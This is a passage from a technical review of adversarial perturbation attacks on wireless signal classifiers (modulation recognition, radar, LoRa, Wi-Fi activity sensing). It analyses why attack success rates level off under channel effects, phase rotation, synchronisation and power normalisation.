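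In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a per-input attack that ignored the channel had almost no effect at low power, and an attack designed for one receiver's channel didn't work on another receiver. They also plotted the success rate of universal attacks against power. A universal attack computed from 40 example signals, with the channel known, did better than attacks with less information about the channel. A perturbation computed on a network of a different design did about as well at high power as an attack that ignored the channel. A low success rate in such a curve may therefore mean that the wrong perturbation reached the receiver, so it is weak evidence about whether the intended one would have worked.

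The attacker also rarely controls the phase at which the perturbation arrives, so Bahramali and colleagues rotate each perturbation $v$ by a random angle $\theta$. Adding 180 degrees to $\theta$ reverses the rotated perturbation, so for half of all angles it pushes an input away from a flat boundary.

In the two-class linear example, the success rate would level off at 50 percent with or without random rotation. Without rotation, a strong perturbation changes the label of every input in one class and none in the other, whereas with random rotation it changes each input's label about half the time. In the random case, an experimenter who saw only the plateau might conclude that half the inputs were immune, although none were.

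The limit at very high power also holds with more classes. The dominant label may differ between angles, but all inputs that arrive with the same angle receive the same label. If the $K$ classes are equally common, the classifier is right on $1/K$ of inputs at every angle, and so overall.

Studies differ on whether the attacker must synchronise with the transmitter. Sadeghi and Larsson found that synchronisation was unnecessary because their perturbation worked nearly as well after a random circular shift. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler write that this is no longer true when the shift is a fraction of a window, but their own timing experiments used per-input attacks. In the radar study, random shifts made a universal attack 36 percent less effective at the highest strength. A perturbation designed to withstand shifts and filtering reached a success rate of 84 percent.

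The difference may arise because the modulation data consists of windows cut from longer transmissions, with no natural starting point, while a radar echo has a definite beginning and shape. LoRa packets also have a definite beginning, with eight identical preambles. Ma and colleagues' attacker listens to two of them to synchronise and may lose up to another millisecond, which is about the length of one preamble at their settings. The perturbation therefore misses between a quarter and three eighths of the signal. Raising the power brought the success rate close to that of a complete, perfectly aligned perturbation, so the lost time increased the power needed without clearly lowering the maximum success rate.

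Receivers may also normalise power. By the earlier derivation, a sufficiently strong perturbation then replaces the signal, which leads to the one-label limit. Normalisation can't have caused the plateau in the LoRa experiment, because the researchers added the perturbation after that step. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) also adds the perturbation after the receiver's automatic gain control, because standard attack algorithms can't compute gradients through that stage.

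The Wi-Fi study tests classifiers that recognise people's activities from how their bodies disturb a signal. It compares unrestricted universal perturbations with ones that vary smoothly over time and frequency, as real indoor signals do. Both kinds had a PSR of $-10$ dB. The success rates are averages over five networks.

| Data | Activities | One-label limit, if equally common | Unrestricted | Physically plausible |
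|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6 | 83% | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| Homes and offices | 5 | 80% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The restricted perturbations had the same maximum power as the unrestricted ones but fewer possible directions. Many signals that resisted them changed label under an unrestricted perturbation, so a realistic attack's low success rate can result from limits on what the attacker can transmit. The study tests universal attacks at only one power, so it doesn't show whether the restricted ones would level off at a lower rate or catch up with more power.
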